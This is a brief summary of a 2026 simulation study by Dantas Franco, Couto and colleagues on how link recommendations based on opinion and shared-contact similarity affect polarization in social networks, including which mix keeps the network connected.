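Real platforms often suggest people with similar interests or shared contacts. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) simulates how such suggestions affect opinions. Its model contains no social dilemma, so it can't show how they affect cooperation.

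In each round, every agent accepts one suggested contact and drops a random existing one. Agents then shift their opinions towards those of their neighbours. With random suggestions, the whole population eventually agrees. When the recommender strongly favours agents with similar opinions, the network splits into two groups of about equal size with opposing views and no ties between them. When it strongly favours agents with shared contacts, the result is usually one large group and many small ones.

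When suggestions depended mostly on similar opinions but also slightly favored people with shared contacts, the network stayed connected and opinions were less extreme.
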